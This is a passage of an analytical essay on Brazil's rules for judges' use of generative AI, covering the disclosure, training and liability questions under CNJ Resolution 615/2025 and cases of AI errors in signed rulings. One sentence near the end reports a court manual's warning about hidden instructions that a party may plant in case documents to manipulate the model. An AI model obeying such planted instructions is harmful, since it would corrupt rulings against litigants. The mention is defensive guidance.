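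The resolution gave litigants less information than it gave courts. Article 18 entitled litigants to clear notice that a court was using an AI system and that the system's proposals were not binding. Article 8 required an explanation that a human authority could audit, but nothing required the court to send it to the litigant. The patient in the example could have learned that the court used AI without learning that the AI had suggested Theme 500.

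The Supreme Court's defence that Victor only makes suggestions would be weak under the CNJ resolution, which covers proposals as well as decisions. But the CNJ has no authority over the Supreme Court, so the resolution did not bind that court. The Superior Court of Justice, which uses Athos to group similar appeals, does answer to the CNJ and had to comply.

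## Generative AI, the responsible judge and the question of disclosure, 2025–2026

The National Council of Justice (CNJ) wrote its 2020 rules for software that sorts cases or makes predictions. By 2025 judges were also using chatbots to summarise files and draft rulings, and the council replaced the old rules with *Resolution No. 615/2025* (2025), which took effect that July. Ferrari defended five of the council's choices in her December 2025 essay. Her account is mostly accurate, but she leaves out two limits on private chatbots and exaggerates how differently the resolution treats private and court tools.

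### Court tools and private subscriptions

Under Article 19, courts should preferably provide the generative tools their judges use. Besides Assis in Rio de Janeiro, Ferrari lists Logos at the Superior Court of Justice, Maria at the Supreme Court and ChatJT in the labour courts. ChatJT can search every labour-court decision and the files of the user's own cases. Ferrari says this reduces invented answers, but she gives no error rate.

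Between ChatJT's launch in March 2025 and that November, more than 26,000 labour judges and staff used it, holding over a million conversations. They also built nearly 17,000 assistants, which are custom versions for particular tasks, such as writing the headnote that summarises a ruling. Ferrari regards these users as co-creators of the tool. But they had shared only about 430 assistants with colleagues, so perhaps nobody except the maker had checked the instructions for the other roughly 97%.

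Judges may also pay for ChatGPT, Claude or another commercial model themselves. Ferrari says that many had already started doing so, and that judicial training schools were teaching judges how to use these models. She adds that a ban would have been hard to enforce because skilled AI use is difficult to detect.

The resolution allows private subscriptions only where the court offers no tool tailored to judicial work. In May 2025 the CNJ opened the drafting assistant Apoia to every court in the country, according to the Portulans Institute. If a tool on the national platform counts as one that the court offers, hardly any judge still qualifies for a private subscription. Ferrari does not discuss how Apoia affects this exception.

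She also omits a rule that judges may not use private models for high-risk purposes, which include assessing evidence in contested cases and deciding how the law applies to particular facts. Drafting is low-risk, even on the merits, if the judge supervises the text and finalises it according to their own instructions. But a draft on the merits has to apply the law to the facts. Whether the judge broke the rule may therefore depend on whether they had reached a decision before asking for the draft, which nobody else can see.

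The other omission is the requirement that judges periodically inform the local office that oversees them if they or their staff use private tools.

### Responsibility, training and confidential data

Under the resolution, a judge who uses a private model remains fully responsible for the decision and the information in it. Ferrari says there is no equivalent rule for institutional systems, and that this gives judges a reason to prefer them. But Article 20 repeats the rule almost word for word for systems that courts buy. For systems that courts build themselves, other articles require a human to review the output and make the final decision. The incentive Ferrari describes is therefore weak at best.

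It is also unclear what consequences this responsibility has for a judge who gets something wrong. According to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice, the resolution contains no penalties, so the general laws on judicial conduct apply.

Ferrari says judges and staff must complete training before they use any large language model, whether private or institutional, but the clause she cites covers only private ones. For systems that courts buy, Article 20 makes the courts responsible for training people before they start. The resolution sets no minimum hours and requires no exam. Ferrari's own training consisted of two courses of several days each, running from eight in the morning to six in the evening. In September 2025 she told the Oxford Institute that courses had moved from explaining AI and its risks to practising with the tools. Practice makes judges faster with a tool, but it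 may not make them better at catching its mistakes. The final resolution does require continuing education on the risks of automation and on critical analysis of AI output, which a December 2024 draft from the National Council of Justice (2024) did not list among its principles.

Ferrari correctly reports that judges may not put sealed documents into private models unless the data have been anonymised at the source or technical measures protect them effectively. She presents institutional systems as the alternative, but the same ban covers systems that courts buy from outside. Belli, Nunes and colleagues (2026) worry in *Courting AI* that companies could, without the parties' knowledge, train their models on documents that judges upload. The resolution prohibits this, but a judge with a personal subscription has to trust the provider's terms. A mistake may also be impossible to undo. According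 to Queiroz (2026), in *Judiciário ganha manual de boas práticas para uso de IA*, Rio de Janeiro's state judicial school warns in a manual that deleting a conversation does not guarantee that the data are deleted.

### Who finds out that a judge used AI

When generative AI helps to draft a ruling, the judge may mention it but does not have to. The court's internal system must automatically record the use of AI for statistics, monitoring and audits. The CNJ amended the resolution in 2026 through Resolution 674, but Queiroz reports that disclosure is still optional and registration compulsory.

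| Who | What they can learn under Resolution 615 |
|---|---|
| The public | Which AI applications the courts use, what each one does and how risky it is |
| The bar association, prosecutors and public defenders | What audit and monitoring reports found, and how a system is configured |
| The court | That generative AI helped to draft a particular ruling |
| The parties to a case | Whether AI helped to draft their ruling, if the judge chooses to tell them |

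As under the 2020 rules, courts must also give their users a general notice about AI, for example on a website or in a leaflet. The notice does not have to say whether the judge used AI in a particular case.

The rules on audits are close to Ferrari's 2018 view that publishing source code does not explain a decision. Auditors must be able to examine a system in practice, but they do not need unrestricted access to its code, as long as there are effective ways to oversee its use of data and its automated decisions. Because the rules refer to "unrestricted" access, they do not rule out an expert inspecting the code in confidence. The final text also gives the bar association access to audit reports, which the December 2024 draft did not.

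Ferrari relies heavily on the internal record. "The system knows when AI has been used," she writes. That is plausible for a tool built into the court's software. But the software cannot detect that a judge pasted in a paragraph from ChatGPT. For private tools, over which the court has the least control, the record depends on judges' own reports and is therefore least reliable. Ferrari's point that banned use is hard to detect applies here as well.

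Even a complete record might show only that the judge used AI. The National Council of Justice requires high-risk systems to also record how much human supervision contributed to a result, but most drafting tools count as low-risk, so the requirement doesn't apply to them.

### Ferrari's case against compulsory disclosure

Ferrari accepts that disclosure could make the courts more transparent and help the public get used to AI. She still defends the rule that makes disclosure optional, mainly because Brazilian judges have never had to describe everything that went into a decision. They need not mention a conversation with a colleague, a textbook they consulted or how they did their research. She thinks a special notice for AI would suggest a false contrast between AI-assisted and "human" decisions, when every decision draws on several tools and sources.

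Law clerks would be an even better comparison for her purposes, since they draft rulings and litigants do not learn who wrote which paragraph. The comparison is persuasive for a single case but weaker across many, because a careless clerk affects one judge's rulings, while a fault in a national tool can recur in thousands. Lawyers would struggle to spot the pattern without knowing which rulings involved the tool.

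Ferrari also fears that a notice would stigmatise AI-assisted decisions and expose judges to public pressure over their methods. She cites no evidence of how litigants react to such notices. Failing to disclose AI use can also cause distrust. In early 2025 a lawyer in São Paulo asked ChatGPT whether AI had written a ruling, and it put the probability at "medium to large". The lawyer asked the state court to annul the ruling, but the court refused for lack of evidence, the Portulans Institute reports. The court was right not to rely on a chatbot's guess, but it might have settled the question in minutes if there had been an internal record of AI use that the parties could consult.

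Finally, she explains why she does not disclose in her rulings that she uses generative AI. She routinely uses it to check grammar and restructure sentences, and occasionally to brainstorm. Neither her court nor the wider judiciary has a consistent practice on disclosure, so if she alone disclosed her use, litigants might think she had treated their cases differently from how other judges would. She prefers to follow her court's practice until there is common guidance.

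That is a reasonable position for one judge, and she is unusually open about it. But it is a poor argument for the rule she defends, because letting each judge choose makes disclosure uneven. Only 5.5% of judges systematically say when they use AI, according to CNJ data reported by Motta in December 2026. The CNJ could end the unevenness by requiring every judge to disclose. Ferrari seems to see this, since she writes that the benefits of disclosure depend on courts adopting it together.

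### Disclosure and the earlier demand for explanations

In 2018 Ferrari and her co-authors wanted a person to be able to explain how particular inputs had influenced a particular decision. A litigant who does not know that the judge used AI cannot ask for that explanation. The internal record would not supply it either, since the entry could be the same whether the judge used AI to correct punctuation or to ask which side should win. Ferrari warns in the 2025 essay that the reasoning behind generative AI's outputs can be opaque.

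She could reply that a risk score like the one in the Loomis case is a claim about the defendant, who needs to be able to answer it, while correcting the grammar of a ruling adds no such claim. The judge's reasons are in writing, and the losing party can appeal against them. If a chatbot suggests a legal ground that neither side raised, the judge already has to put it to the parties under the rules on *contraditório*, wherever the idea came from.

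This reply works well for grammar and style, but less well for the other uses the optional rule covers. In a survey cited by the Portulans Institute, 27% of judges had used generative AI for work. Of those, about 71% had used it to get information on a topic, 65% to create text and 47% to summarise texts. Ferrari's habits are more cautious than many of her colleagues'.

Suppose a man is sued over a debt and the case file runs to 600 pages. The judge reads an AI summary that leaves out the man's receipt, and rules against him. He can appeal and point to the receipt without knowing about the summary. Suppose instead that the summary includes the receipt but describes a hesitant witness as certain. The judge believes the witness and writes coherent reasons. On appeal, this looks like an ordinary judgment about credibility, which is hard to overturn. If the man knew that the judge had worked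 from a summary, he could ask the appeal court to compare it with the recording of the hearing.

So Ferrari's own editing is compatible with her earlier work, but the rule she defends conflicts with it, at least when a model summarises evidence or drafts reasons. Her brainstorming could be compatible or not, depending on what she asks. The CNJ could require a notice for summaries, legal research and drafting while exempting language editing. It already makes a similar distinction in its risk categories, where improving or formatting a person's work is low-risk if the substance stays the same.

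### Errors in signed decisions

Judges have already signed rulings with serious AI errors. In a 2024 case described by the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice, a clerk used ChatGPT to draft a judgment and did not tell the judge, who signed it. The judgment contained false facts and invented precedents, and according to the institute the defendant was wrongly convicted. A regional inspectorate found no disciplinary offence by either of them and closed the matter. The CNJ then decided to investigate, but the outcome is confidential, so the public cannot tell whether being "fully responsible" had any consequences for the judge.

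In Maranhão, a judge who had averaged 80 decisions a month issued 969 final decisions in August 2024, or about one every 11 minutes over 22 eight-hour working days. Investigators found citations of non-existent case law and generic rulings that did not address the details of the cases. The jump in output had drawn their attention, so a judge who used AI just as carelessly but issued 120 decisions a month might have gone unnoticed.

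More recently, a court in Santa Catarina published an order that still contained the instructions to the AI, as Pedrosa (2026) reported in September in *Despacho em SC usa IA com comandos antes de decisão judicial*. It is hard to believe that anyone read the final version closely before it went out.

Disclosure does not guarantee care either. In March 2025 a judge in the Federal District added a warning to a decision, saying that AI had helped to write it and that it might still contain errors despite human review. The Portulans Institute objects that this seemed to shift responsibility to the tool. The parties at least knew to check the decision.

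The institute also doubts that humans will properly review every draft. Galileu, a tool at a labour court in Rio Grande do Sul, reportedly drafted 1,954 decisions in April 2025 alone. Belli and colleagues argue that when a judge starts from an AI summary, the software has already selected the facts that seem to matter, and that a first draft can frame the final ruling even if it contains no mistakes. This is plausible, but their evidence is research on how suggested numbers and irrelevant factors sway people, not tests of judges using AI drafts.

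Judge Roberto Luiz Corcioli Filho moved to a civil court in São Paulo expecting to depend on AI for its huge volume of repetitive work. He said in an interview for *Judiciário vive transição da IA sob entusiasmo, desconfiança e desafios para controle* (Galf, 2026) that he constantly tells his team to check everything. *IA no Judiciário* (Rangel, 2026) reports that the appeal judge Pedro Feu Rosa criticised the haphazard use of AI and argued for simplifying the justice system.

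The Rio manual sensibly advises judges to look up every legal reference in the original source, to make sure that the AI has not presented a party's allegation as a proven fact, and to watch for hidden instructions that a party may have planted in a document to manipulate the model. But the manual is only guidance, and Queiroz points out that it does not show how courts would verify that judges follow it.

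### How judges respond to algorithmic advice

The best evidence on whether judges resist bad advice comes from research on American risk scores. In 2025, Eli Ben-Michael, James Greiner, Kosuke Imai and colleagues published an analysis of 1,891 pretrial cases in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a trial randomised whether the judge saw a risk assessment. Seeing it did not significantly improve the accuracy of decisions about cash bail.

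In a study published in 2024, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac examined sentencing in Virginia after the state introduced risk scores. Judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, but Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges also consistently departed from the scores by being lenient with young defendants, and they seemed to use the scores less over time.

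In a 2020 experiment by Jennifer Skeem, Nicholas Scurich and John Monahan, 340 judges read about a hypothetical defendant, with or without risk information. The information made them less likely to imprison a relatively affluent defendant and more likely to imprison a relatively poor one.

These judges did not simply obey the software, so automation bias alone does not describe their behaviour. But their involvement did not reliably make the results better or fairer. The problem may be worse with generative AI than these findings suggest, because a judge can reject a risk score he or she disagrees with, but one who has read only a summary of the file cannot notice what it left out and is still responsible for the resulting error.

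A responsible judge is therefore not a sufficient safeguard, especially when judges have so little time for each case. Brazil's courts could test how well this safeguard works by keeping each AI draft alongside the signed ruling, so that auditors could see how often judges make substantive changes. The training schools could go further by giving judges drafts with planted mistakes, such as an invented precedent or a misdescribed witness, and counting how many errors the judges catch.
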